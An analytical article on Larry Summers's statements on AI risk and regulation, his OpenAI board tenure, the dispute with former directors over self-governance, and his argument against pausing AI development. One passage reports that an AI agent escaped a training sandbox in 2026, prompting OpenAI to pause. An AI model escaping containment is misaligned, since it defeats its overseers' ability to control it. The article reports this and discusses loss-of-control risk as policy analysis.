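# Larry Summers on AI risk, safety and government regulation

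## Summers's regulatory record and first remarks on AI, to November 2023

Lawrence "Larry" Summers (born 1954) is an American economist who was Treasury Secretary under President Bill Clinton, then president of Harvard University, and later director of the National Economic Council under President Barack Obama. From November 2023 to November 2025 he sat on the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He left days after Congress released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

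OpenAI's stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some researchers and some heads of AI companies think AGI poses an existential risk, meaning that humanity could die out or permanently lose control of its future. They disagree about whether to guard against this through state regulation or through self-governance, in which a company voluntarily limits its own conduct through its board, charter and internal rules. Summers had earlier, as a government official, helped keep another fast-growing industry free of new rules. As an economist, he spoke of AI mainly as a general-purpose technology, one that, like electricity, changes production across the whole economy.

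### Career and business ties

Summers became a tenured professor at Harvard at 28. After two years as chief economist of the World Bank, he joined the Treasury in 1993, rose to deputy secretary in 1995 and ran the department from July 1999 to January 2001. He was president of Harvard from 2001 to 2006 and left amid conflict with the faculty, partly over a speech in which he suggested that differences in aptitude helped explain why so few women held senior posts in science. He returned to government in January 2009 to direct the National Economic Council, which coordinates economic policy for the president, and stayed about two years.

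In between and afterwards, he worked for financial and technology firms. In 2008 he earned $5.2 million from the hedge fund D. E. Shaw, for one day's work a week, and another $2.8 million from speeches, according to Axios's *Who is Larry Summers, the controversial pick to join OpenAI's board*. He later consulted for Citigroup and Nasdaq, joined the boards of the payments firm Block and the lender Lending Club, and advised Digital Currency Group, a cryptocurrency company. He praised its "great potential" before the authorities charged the company and its founder with defrauding more than 230,000 investors.

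Since 2011 Summers had been a special adviser to Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm that was also an OpenAI investor, as Confino (2023) noted in *Larry Summers, who more and more thinks ‘ChatGPT is coming for the cognitive class’*.

### The derivatives decision

An over-the-counter derivative is a contract made directly between two parties, not through an exchange, whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a currency or a share price. On 7 May 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures trading, asked in a "concept release" whether this market needed new rules. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission objected at once. On 5 June they sent Congress a bill that would temporarily bar the CFTC from writing new rules on swaps, the main type of contract at issue, while a working group of regulators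 spent up to a year studying the market.

Summers, then deputy secretary, defended the bill on legal and competitive grounds before a Senate committee on 30 July. He argued in *Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony Before the Senate Committee* that if swaps counted as futures, those based on certain securities might be illegal and unenforceable, because the CFTC had no power to exempt them from the requirement to trade on an exchange. Merely raising the question therefore unsettled a market with a notional value of around $26 trillion. Dealers had also reportedly begun to move business abroad, and Summers argued from the history of London's markets that "early dominance of a fast-moving industry should not be ceded lightly".

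He then argued that government had regulated financial instruments to protect retail investors from unscrupulous traders or to prevent manipulation, and he saw little scope for either problem where the parties were "largely sophisticated financial institutions". He said there was no clear evidence of a need for more regulation, and that its proponents "must bear the burden of demonstrating that need". He granted that people could abuse derivatives, acknowledged the worry that these markets might deepen a sudden crash, and asked Congress to give the CFTC more power to protect retail customers in some currency products. But his two reasons for regulating did not cover the losses that a failed contract causes for people who were not party to it.

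Brooksley Born, who chaired the CFTC, opposed the bill at the same hearing. She told senators that her agency had "significant concerns" about a proposal that would stop it from acting (Born 1998, *Testimony of Brooksley Born, Chairperson, Commodity Futures Trading Commission*). The Treasury's side prevailed. In November 1999 the working group, which Summers by then chaired, unanimously recommended legal changes that would, according to the Treasury Department (1999), create legal certainty and reduce systemic risk. In June 2000 Summers called the resulting bill "an important step" (Summers 2000, *Testimony of Lawrence H. Summers on the Commodity Futures Modernization Act*), and Congress passed it that December.

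Unregulated derivatives played a central part in the 2008 financial crisis. The insurer AIG had sold swaps that protected other firms against losses on mortgage-linked securities, and it needed a government rescue when those securities fell. Summers, who was back in the White House, told ABC in March 2009 that what had happened at AIG was outrageous, citing "the way it was not regulated, the way no one was watching". A month earlier he had quoted a line attributed to John Maynard Keynes about changing one's opinion when circumstances change. Neither remark amounted to saying that his advice in the 1990s was wrong. In April 2010, Clinton said that the advice he had taken from Summers was wrong. Later that year, while Summers was still at the National Economic Council, Obama signed the Dodd–Frank Act, which put most swaps under federal regulation.

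By 2023 Summers was speaking more favorably of regulation. That September he discussed it as a way to create "frameworks in which freedom can flourish", in a technology conference talk listed by the Harvard Kennedy School (2023). In April, a month after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, he told the Economic Club of New York (2023) that he had more than once heard bank supervisors refer to the bank they supervised as "we". He took this as a sign of a problem in supervisory culture.

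The 1998 testimony is still the fullest statement of how Summers reasoned, while in office, about a new industry whose risks nobody had measured. Two of its arguments reappear in debates about AI: that regulators must first show a need for rules, and that strict domestic rules give foreign competitors the lead. People who fear an AI catastrophe want developers to bear the burden of proof, because the need for regulation might become evident only when a disaster happens.

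### Remarks on AI before the board seat

Summers had mentioned AI in his economic writing for years. Equitable Growth's *Reviewing Lawrence H. Summers’s Review of Piketty III* (2014) quotes his guess that the main story of the future would be the "devastating consequences" of robots, AI and similar technologies for people who do routine work. But he disagreed with commentators who blamed automation for the slow recovery after 2008, and the Roosevelt Institute's *The One Where Larry Summers Demolished the Robots and Skills Arguments* (2015) praises his rebuttal.

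His best-known early statement was a reply to Steven Mnuchin, Donald Trump's first Treasury Secretary, who said in March 2017 that the loss of American jobs to AI was 50 to 100 years away and "not even on my radar screen". The Washington Post published the reply on 27 March 2017, but later coverage often gives the wrong year. Bloomberg's *Larry Summers Jumps to Center of AI Stage With OpenAI Board Seat* (2023), for example, dates it to 2018. The line Bloomberg quotes from it, "The robots are coming", appears only in the headline, *The robots are coming, whether Trump’s Treasury secretary admits it or not*.

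Summers (2017) compared Mnuchin's view to creationism in biology. He wrote that self-driving vehicles alone would affect millions of jobs within 15 years and that AI was already changing retailing, banking and medicine. He believed technological change did good on balance but was less sure that it would create as many jobs as it destroyed. Murray (2017) sided with Mnuchin in *Give Mnuchin a Break*. Summers was writing about narrow systems that companies were already building or using, rather than AGI, for which fifty years or more was a defensible guess in 2017.

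In a radio interview the next month, Brancaccio (2017) asked Summers about a proposal from Microsoft founder Bill Gates to tax robots that replace workers. Summers thought it illogical to single out robots when dishwashers and word processors had displaced people too. He preferred "enlarging the pie as much as possible" and then sharing it fairly. He said that trying to stop technology was not "a viable strategy" even if the whole world adopted it, and was "even less viable for a single country in international competition".

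This argument is about lost jobs, where it has some force because a richer society can compensate the people who lose out. It is harder to apply to existential risk, because nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. His point about competition, which he had also made about derivatives in 1998, still applies there.

Summers returned to international rivalry in a December 2018 Financial Times article on trade with China, *Washington may bluster but cannot stifle the Chinese economy*. He wrote that it would be a "seismic event" for the United States to lose its place as the largest economy, and that also losing the lead in information technology, AI and biotech, which he thought plausible though not certain, would magnify "the trauma" (Summers, 2018). Bloomberg later described the article as a warning of "economic catastrophe" if the United States lost its lead in AI and biotechnology,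 which is stronger than what he wrote. Summers advised accepting China's growth and settling specific disputes, and did not call for a technological race. He argued that trying to hold China down would fail and would strengthen the most anti-American people in Beijing.

Summers made larger claims about AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. He told Bloomberg's television channel on 9 December (date from Harvard Kennedy School, 2022) that ChatGPT could be the most important general-purpose technology "since the wheel or fire". According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, he also spoke that year of "opportunities and threats" and said there was "no assurance at all" that advances in AI would lead to progressive outcomes.

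In April 2023 Summers wrote on X that ChatGPT was "coming for the cognitive class", meaning that AI would affect well-paid mental work before work that depends on physical presence or personal contact. In an essay for Harvard Kennedy School's HKS Magazine, he explained that AI would take over the doctor's task of hearing symptoms and making a diagnosis before it changed the nurse's task of helping patients out of bed. It would affect traders before salespeople, and authors before booksellers. He took some satisfaction in the fact that professionals who had told factory workers to accept structural change would now face it themselves, and said it would be "interesting to see how they respond".

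Summers used the same idea to explain the alarm about AI. In a Bloomberg interview that Confino quotes, he said the "hysteria" came partly from the fact that "the people who write articles and their friends" were now at risk. This is a plausible explanation of anxiety about jobs, but it does not address the worries of the AI researchers who had begun to warn publicly about a loss of control.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of new technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Later that year Altman signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Summers appears to have made no public comment on the pause letter or on human extinction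 before he joined OpenAI's board.

Summers came closest to warning of an AI catastrophe in one sentence of his HKS Magazine essay. He wrote that, looking back on the Industrial Revolution after 200 years, we see extraordinary benefits but also "the carnage and catastrophe of the first half of the 20th century". He did not spell out the comparison, but he probably meant that a technology can upset societies so badly that they go to war. That is a graver fear than unemployment, but it is different from the fear of losing control of the machines. In the same issue, his Harvard colleague Sheila Jasanoff discussed the pause letter at length and argued that America's habit of leaving new technology to self-regulation would fall short. Summers addressed neither subject in his essay.

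### The appointment

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Four days later, the company announced that he would return under a new "initial board" of three: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair; Adam D'Angelo, who stayed on from the old board; and Summers, a surprise choice. The announcement did not explain why Summers was chosen. Bloomberg expected him to help recruit a fuller board and sort out the company's governance, and noted his deep ties to Wall Street and Washington.

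Critics responded within a day. Jeff Hauser, who directs the Revolving Door Project, a progressive group that tracks links between government and business, called the choice proof that OpenAI was "unserious about the interests of humanity". He criticized Summers for promoting cryptocurrency and "inflation hysteria", and said the appointment should heighten fears that AI would benefit only "the richest and most opportunistic". Common Dreams also quoted the economist and journalist Nomi Prins, who focused on Summers's derivatives record and ranked him first among those responsible for the 2008 crisis. Neither critic cited anything he had said about AI safety, and he had said almost nothing about it. They argued from his record in finance, and the best support for their case is the reasoning in the 1998 testimony, which any new industry could use.

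There was also a case in his favour, though nobody quoted by Bloomberg, Axios or Confino made it explicitly. The new board needed members whose standing did not depend on OpenAI, and Summers had run a government department and presidents of his party had sought his advice. He knew how regulators work and could speak to them as a former colleague, which might make it easier for officials to learn what the company was doing. His advisory role at Andreessen Horowitz weakens the claim to independence, though Bloomberg noted that he had taken no public part in the firm's recent investments. Good connections in Washington can also help a company fend off regulation as well as cooperate with it.

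Summers declined to tell Axios why he had joined or what he hoped to achieve. Soon afterwards, at an event recorded by the Harvard Kennedy School (2023), while he was still working through his "onboarding packet", he said he was glad of the chance to learn about the technology and help see it "pushed forward in a safe way". He was more guarded about AI's importance than he had been a year earlier, saying it was still unresolved whether AI was the kind of development that comes once a decade or once a millennium.

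## The OpenAI board and the dispute over self-governance, November 2023 to May 2024

Unlike most companies, OpenAI was controlled by a non-profit. The non-profit's directors had a duty to its mission of making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and they could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023 four of them dismissed Altman: D'Angelo; Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on strategy at a research center for security and technology. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" but gave no examples. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from the board. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, offered both men jobs. Of some 770 employees, 745, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board did.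 The turmoil also endangered a sale of shares that valued the company at $86 billion. Within five days Altman had his job back, though not his board seat, and Toner and McCauley were leaving the board.

Text messages released in 2026 at the trial of a lawsuit by OpenAI's co-founder Elon Musk show how Summers got his seat. According to GeekWire's *Strong, strong no*, Altman proposed the board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo to Microsoft's executives while negotiating his return. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought Summers was smart "but so mercurial" and "too risky a proposition". Altman replied that he would accept it, given his conversations with Summers, and asked whether Microsoft could live with it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, asked to call Summers that night.

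Summers and Taylor later wrote that the old board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve. Both accounts can be true, since a compromise needed each side's consent. Altman therefore had a say in choosing the people who would soon judge his conduct. Nadella testified that the board could have ignored Microsoft's suggestions. When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of his own candidates had a background in safety, Nadella answered that he did not think safety was the problem. But Rosie Campbell, who worked on the risks of AGI at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified that she had worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

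Summers made his first public statement as a director on 1 December 2023, on Bloomberg Television. He said OpenAI's work was "extraordinarily important" and the company had to be a "corporation with a conscience". He added that it had to be ready to cooperate with officials on regulation, national security and the development of the technology. When the interviewer asked whether he had a plan for governing the company safely, he replied, "I've been on the job two days", according to Bloomberg News' *Larry Summers Says OpenAI Technology ‘Extraordinarily Important’* (2023).

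That was a fair answer on the second day, but the two phrases he did offer suggest different approaches. A company that relies on its conscience is governing itself. Cooperation with officials involves the state, but a company can choose how far to cooperate, whereas it has to obey a law. Summers did not say what should happen if OpenAI's conscience conflicted with the government's judgment.

### The WilmerHale review

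The new board's first large task was to find out why the old one had acted. It set up a special committee, chaired by Summers and Taylor, which hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, executives and the old board's advisers, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They looked at complaints the old board had received and others they found themselves. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024.

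According to the summary, "a breakdown in trust" between Altman and the old board had led to his dismissal. The decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", nor out of worries about the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors, customers and business partners. The old directors had believed they were easing a management problem and had not foreseen that they would destabilize the company. They had acted in a hurry, without warning the people most affected, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They had been within their "broad discretion" to dismiss him, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

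WilmerHale found that the old board could lawfully have either dismissed Altman or kept him, but did not conclude that dismissing him was the wrong choice. It also concluded that the statement of 17 November had accurately set out the board's decision and its reasons. Since that statement cited a lack of candor, the lawyers were confirming that the directors had given their real motive. The summary contains no finding on whether Altman had in fact misled them. Taylor went a little further in the directors' favor when he presented the results, saying that the review had found that they "acted in good faith", as OODA Loop reported.

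The new board went further than the lawyers had, declaring unanimously that Altman and Brockman were "the right leaders for OpenAI" and giving Altman back his seat. It also elected three more directors, tightened the conflict-of-interest policy, and created a mission committee and an anonymous whistleblower hotline. The hotline was a sensible response to what had happened, because it let employees report problems without going through management. But OpenAI had adopted the hotline and the other changes itself, and could later reverse them.

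Outsiders have had little chance to check the review because OpenAI has published only the summary. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that many employees and executives had expected a written report, but none was released. Altman recalled that the new directors had received the details orally, which someone involved in the process disputes. The summary mentions several briefings to the special committee. The public therefore has to take the word of the committee that commissioned the review, and the committee's two chairs later cited the review in their own defense. This doesn't make the findings false, and companies often keep their lawyers' advice confidential.

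Musk sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich insiders. In July 2025 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over documents about Sam Altman's firing, according to *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit* (Eslinger, 2025). In February 2026 Musk asked the court to keep WilmerHale's findings from the jury. He argued that OpenAI meant to present a one-sided summary while limiting scrutiny of the report's scope and independence, and that jurors might defer to a famous law firm rather than weigh the facts (*Musk Moves to Exclude Law Firm's OpenAI Probe From Jury*, PYMNTS, 2026).

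Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers largely agreed to exclude the WilmerHale investigation. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) allowed OpenAI's witnesses to say that the company had consulted lawyers about the dismissal, but not that a prominent firm had carried out an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied. The judge reasoned that if OpenAI relied on the investigation, Musk would need to be free to attack it, and the jury would have to sit through "a mini-trial on the investigation itself". She did not find that WilmerHale had done its work badly.

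The jury heard from both former directors on video. In her deposition, McCauley described "buckets of concerns" about Altman, including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior staff. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. Toner testified that she "was used to the board not being ... informed about things", according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. Their testimony fits the summary's account of a breakdown in trust and gives some of the causes it omits. However, both women had a stake in defending their decision, and the verdict did not settle who was right. The jurors sided with OpenAI in under two hours, after its lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

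### The exchange in The Economist

Toner and McCauley had made their case publicly two years before the trial, in an article in The Economist on 26 May 2024. They had joined the board hoping that OpenAI's structure would bind it to the public interest, but their time there had convinced them that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit, and they called on governments to regulate. They also repeated a charge that senior staff had brought to them, that Altman had created "a toxic culture of lying".

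Sutskever and Jan Leike had just left OpenAI when the article came out. Together they had led the "superalignment" team, which studied the long-term dangers of AI, and the company had dissolved it. Leike and Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, had voiced concerns about safety when they left.

Summers and Taylor replied in the same magazine on 30 May. They relied mostly on the review in discussing the events of November. They said they did not accept the former directors' claims, and that their first step on joining the board had been to commission the outside review, to which Toner and McCauley had given "ample input". They wrote that its findings "rejected the idea that any kind of AI safety concern necessitated Mr Altman's ...". They also said that in six months of almost daily contact with the company they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues". They regretted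 that Toner kept returning to matters that, in their view, the review had examined thoroughly.

They were more conciliatory on regulation. They wrote that OpenAI supported "effective regulation of artificial general intelligence" and that Altman had "implored" lawmakers to regulate AI. They cited talks with governments around the world, OpenAI's voluntary safety and security commitments to the White House, and the company's newly formed safety committee. The board was taking "commensurate steps to ensure safety and security", according to Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024).

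### Safety and candor

Critics thought that Summers and Taylor had answered a charge nobody had made. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, pointed out that the old board had said it fired Altman because he was not candid, and had never claimed an immediate danger. Summers and Taylor's reply quoted WilmerHale's finding on safety but left out its finding about the breakdown in trust, which OpenAI had published on its website and which both men must have known about. The AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz made the same objection that week to a statement in which Taylor had relied on the same safety finding. Mowshowitz thought that by denying things Toner had not alleged and leaving her actual claims unanswered, Taylor came close to confirming those claims.

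In a podcast interview the same week as the Economist article, Toner said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board and in some cases lied to it outright. She said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that after she published a research paper, Altman had told other directors untrue things to push her off the board. She also said he had several times given the board "inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes" at the company, which made it almost impossible for the board to know how well those processes worked.

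The last of these complaints is the most damaging to the reply because it concerns both candor and safety. A board that sees no danger in its current products may still be unable to tell whether the next one is safe if the only person who can inform it does not do so reliably. Marcus makes this connection too, although he spends most of his essay insisting that the dispute was about trust. At the trial, David Schizer, a former law school dean whom Musk's side paid as an expert on non-profits, put the point in terms of a director's duty. Musk's lawyer asked him to suppose that Altman had released a version of GPT-4 without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model later proved safe. His answer to a hypothetical is not evidence that this happened, but it explains why a lack of candor is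 hard to separate from a safety concern.

The release of ChatGPT was the only one of Toner's examples that Summers and Taylor addressed. They did not dispute that the board had not known about it in advance, but wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project and that it ran on GPT-3.5, a model that had been available for more than eight months. Marcus objected that programmers had used the earlier model as a tool, whereas ChatGPT was a product for the general public, and that the board should have known it was coming. Mowshowitz was more lenient because almost nobody foresaw how popular ChatGPT would be. He thought the lapse, taken alone, was a serious failure of process but not a very big deal.

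Their own experience of Altman is also weak evidence. He had just lost his job, briefly, over his dealings with the previous board, so he had good reason to be open with the new one. His good behavior toward them over six months in 2024 tells us little about how he behaved in the years before.

Summers and Taylor's reply still has a good deal in its favor. They had seen far more evidence than their critics, including interviews with both Toner and McCauley, and then publicly endorsed Altman's leadership. Toner and McCauley had also gone beyond the question of candor. They had criticized OpenAI's approach to safety in an article about regulating a dangerous technology, and many readers would have inferred that the board fired Altman because he was doing something unsafe, an inference that WilmerHale's finding corrects. The former directors had also dismissed Altman without hearing his side,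 and six months later they asked the public to accept a grave charge against him without publishing their evidence. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, thought that they had meant well, but that the problems were not severe enough to justify firing Altman and that they had owed everyone a clear explanation.

On that view, it was reasonable for the new board to tell the public that an inquiry had looked into the matter and that the company should move on. But this defense supports the decision to keep Altman more than it supports the way the two directors argued for it. They could have written that trust had broken down, that they had examined why, and that they thought it could be repaired. This would have been consistent with everything in the summary and would have answered Toner's complaint directly.

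### What remained in dispute

Both pairs of directors said they wanted governments to regulate AI, but they disagreed about whether OpenAI's internal checks had failed. Toner and McCauley saw regulation as the remedy for a failure they had watched from the inside. Summers and Taylor presented it as an addition to oversight that was already working.

The difference affects what a law would have to contain. If boards can rely on what their executives tell them, regulators can too, and the law can largely consist of good company practice written into rules. If a chief executive can keep information even from his own directors, officials need the power to inspect companies themselves and to punish false statements. "Effective regulation" could mean either approach, or very little regulation at all. Business Insider noted that Altman, while calling for regulation, had also said he was "super nervous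 about regulatory overreach". Summers and Taylor used the phrase "effective regulation" about artificial general intelligence, which did not yet exist. For the systems that OpenAI was already selling, the steps they listed were a committee within the company and promises that no court could enforce.

The OpenAI case is limited evidence about self-governance in general, because the board's defeat has two plausible explanations and one episode is not enough to determine which counts for more. The old board had all the formal power it needed over its chief executive, but when it used that power, employees and investors with a great deal of money at stake reversed the decision in less than a week, as Toner and McCauley's argument would predict. WilmerHale's account of a rushed and unexplained dismissal suggests another cause: employees who are given no reasons for the removal of a leader they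 like may revolt whether or not they own shares. A board that had prepared and published its case might have held out. Even so, a safeguard that works only when part-time directors handle a crisis almost perfectly is a fragile protection against the worst outcomes, and Summers and Taylor did not argue that it would work better next time.

OpenAI has since moved toward the former directors' conclusion. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on 9 September 2026, ten months after Summers left the board, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2026), called on Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements for the most capable systems, with common testing, independent assessment and rules for reporting incidents. He conceded that the leading laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing the gravest risks. The prospect of AI speeding up the development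 of better AI, he wrote, "demands more than voluntary commitments", which were a large part of what Summers and Taylor had offered in 2024. Lehane gave rising capabilities as the reason for the change and did not mention any failure of OpenAI's board, so a defender of Summers and Taylor could say that voluntary measures were enough for the systems of 2024. His statement also does not show that Toner and McCauley were right about Altman. But he did ask Congress to require independent assessment, which a regulator would want if it could not simply trust what a company's executives said.

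## A strong public role without a pause or general nationalisation, June to December 2024

On 21 June 2024, three weeks after the exchange in The Economist, Summers gave Bloomberg his own view of what governments should do about AI. He asked whether we could "avoid the catastrophes" and said that AI could not be left only to its developers. But he opposed stopping it, because that would "cede the field" to adversaries and to the irresponsible. In Bloomberg's *Larry Summers Talks Retail and AI*, an undated conversation with the presenter David Westin, he argued that generative AI differs from other technologies because it can improve itself, and that this strengthens the case for government to make sure that people use it for good.

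This departed from his 1998 testimony on derivatives, in which he had told the advocates of regulation to prove the need for it. He now accepted a strong public role because of what AI might become, before any disaster had shown that such a role was necessary. He was much less definite about what the role should be, and in his longer interviews that year he proposed no law, agency or safety test.

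### Which catastrophes

Summers came closest to listing his concerns about AI at an event around the same time, recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *C. Peter McColough Series on International Economics With Lawrence H. Summers*. Esther Dyson, a technology writer and investor, asked how to stop companies with predatory business models from misusing AI. Summers called that one of his lesser concerns. He was more worried about "the wrong people using it for the wrong purposes" and about fakes that would undermine communication and dialogue.

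Both of these are forms of misuse, in which an AI system does something bad because its user wants it to. Misuse could be catastrophic, for example if AI helped terrorists make a biological weapon. Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people who built it, is a different danger. Summers did not mention it, even when another audience member asked him to assume that within ten years machines would do almost everything better than almost everyone. He compared such a world to Qatar, where natural resources bring in great wealth with little work, and talked about how to share the wealth and what people would do all day. This was a fair answer to a question about work and social policy, but many researchers start from the same assumption when they argue that humanity could lose control of AI.

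Summers appears never to have given a public estimate of the chance of human extinction. His closest figure concerned AI's historical importance. He told the Council that there was a 50 percent chance that history books written in 2300 would treat the wars and rivalries of 2020 to 2040 as less important than the groundwork laid for AI, and he repeated the "even money" odds that December. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports extinction estimates of 10 to 20 percent from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, as high as 20 percent from Musk, and above 10 percent within a decade from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic. Without a similar estimate from Summers, it is hard to tell how much danger he thought worth accepting to stay ahead.

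### The argument against stopping

Summers put the "cede the field" argument in a sentence or two. Written out in full, it needs four premises:

1. If responsible developers stop or slow down, adversaries and irresponsible developers will carry on.
2. Those others will then be more likely to take the lead.
3. AI is more dangerous in their hands.
4. The added danger is greater than whatever safety the responsible developers gain by slowing down.

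It follows that responsible developers should keep going. This conclusion depends mostly on the fourth premise, which is a claim about quantities. The figures in the following example are invented for illustration and are not Summers's. Suppose that a careful developer has an 80 percent chance of leading the field, and that the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent if it leads and 15 percent if a rival does. The total risk is then 80 percent of 5 plus 20 percent of 15, or 7 percent.

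| | Chance that the careful developer leads | Risk if it leads | Risk if a rival leads | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows | 80% | 5% | 15% | 7% |
| The careful developer slows alone | 50% | 3% | 15% | 9% |
| Everyone slows | 80% | 3% | 9% | 4.2% |

On these numbers, Summers is right about slowing alone. It makes the careful developer's own system safer, but the rival takes the lead often enough that the total risk rises. Even if slowing removed the careful developer's own risk, the total would still be 7.5 percent. But the result depends on how much slowing reduces the careful developer's chance of leading. If that chance fell only to 70 percent, the total would be 6.6 percent, and slowing alone would reduce the risk. It would also reduce the risk if the rival were no more dangerous than the careful developer. Anyone making the argument therefore has to say how close the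 competition is and how much more dangerous it would be, and Summers did neither.

The argument doesn't apply to the last row, where everyone slows down. Nobody cedes anything in that case, and the total risk is the lowest of the three. The example leaves out the benefits that people lose while they wait for better AI. Summers would certainly count those losses, but they raise a separate objection from the one about adversaries.

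His wording also leaves room for some pauses. He objected to slowing AI "for the sake of slowing it down", but a company that delays a model to finish a safety test, or a government that orders a halt after an accident, has another reason. A government with the strong role he wanted could also deal with part of the problem he described with his two groups of rivals, because American law can bind an irresponsible company in California even though it cannot bind a foreign adversary.

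### Slowing together

By 2026 many people at the leading companies accepted Summers's first premise but drew a different conclusion from it. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of the main AI laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not ask for a pause. According to The Decoder's summary, they reasoned that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down on its own, and that nobody has yet built the means to coordinate. The signatories wanted to reduce that pressure, which Summers treated as a reason to keep going. In its September call for legislation, OpenAI likewise promised to support international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

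That month, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with an exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese version said "AI". Such a channel can stop an accident from turning into a confrontation. It does not oblige either country to slow down, so the first premise remains mostly intact. But two governments that can discuss incidents are better placed to discuss limits later.

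Altman and Brockman went further on 30 November 2026, a year after Summers had left their board. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they proposed that the laboratories agree on limits on how far superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may surpass people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a laboratory would have to show that it had enough safeguards before it passed each threshold. To measure capability, Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this measure a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

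The proposal is meant to reach the outcome in the last row of the table, but it does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that cheated. If the careful developer keeps the agreement while its rivals secretly break it, the total risk in the example goes back up to 9 percent, so the agreement is better than an open race only if the rivals are at least about 42 percent likely to comply. Inspection raises that chance, and governments are better able than companies to inspect a competitor or punish it. An agreement among laboratories would therefore probably still need the public role that Summers called for in 2024.

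Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had also slowed down alone in September 2026, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it. They said this came "at a real competitive cost". Summers's argument predicts that disadvantage, but OpenAI paused despite it. This suggests that his argument is not decisive in every case, at least for a developer with a specific fault to fix.

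### Computing, the Moon and the bomb

In an interview that the Harvard Kennedy School lists under 22 October 2024, *Larry Summers — AGI and the Next Industrial Revolution* (Walker, 2024), the Australian podcaster Joseph Walker asked Summers for a "Larry Summers checklist" of conditions under which the government should nationalise AI. Summers doubted the premise, calling it "ahistoric" to treat nationalisation as the main way for governments to take responsibility for a technology. He said computing had transformed everything since the 1960s, including everything the military does, but "it never would have been a good idea to nationalise computing". The government had not nationalised the Moon landing either, he said, though it "exerted huge degrees of control" over the project. He was open to nationalising particular things, but had no good sense of which parts of AI production were the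 best candidates.

The comparison with computing shows that private companies can develop a technology that is vital to national defense. It is less reassuring about catastrophe, because computer failures usually did local damage, and engineers and lawmakers could learn from them and try again. Summers had said earlier in the interview that AI might matter more than any past technology because "fire doesn't make more fire", whereas AI can improve itself. If that difference is large enough to justify a strong role for government, the history of computing is a poor guide to how strong the role should be, because computers did not improve themselves.

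The Moon landing is a better comparison, but it supports more state control than Summers may have intended. Private contractors built the rockets and spacecraft, but President John F. Kennedy set the goal, Congress paid for it, and NASA, a government agency, approved the designs and decided when to fly. After a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test in January 1967, NASA flew no crews for more than a year and a half while engineers redesigned the capsule, even though it was racing the Soviet Union. An American government with similar authority over AI could order a pause without owning any of the companies. In 2024 OpenAI raised its own money, set its own goals and decided for itself when a model was ready.

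He left nuclear technology out of this answer, although he had brought it up himself. He had told Walker that learning about AI was a little like being present "at the moment when nuclear became possible". At the Council on Foreign Relations, he had said that the world would not have done well if the physicists at Los Alamos, where the United States designed the atomic bomb, had been given authority over nuclear technology. He said they would have spread it around and put some academic gathering in charge. He concluded that AI "can't be left to the AI geniuses", but added that General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project for the army, would not have done well without the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer either.

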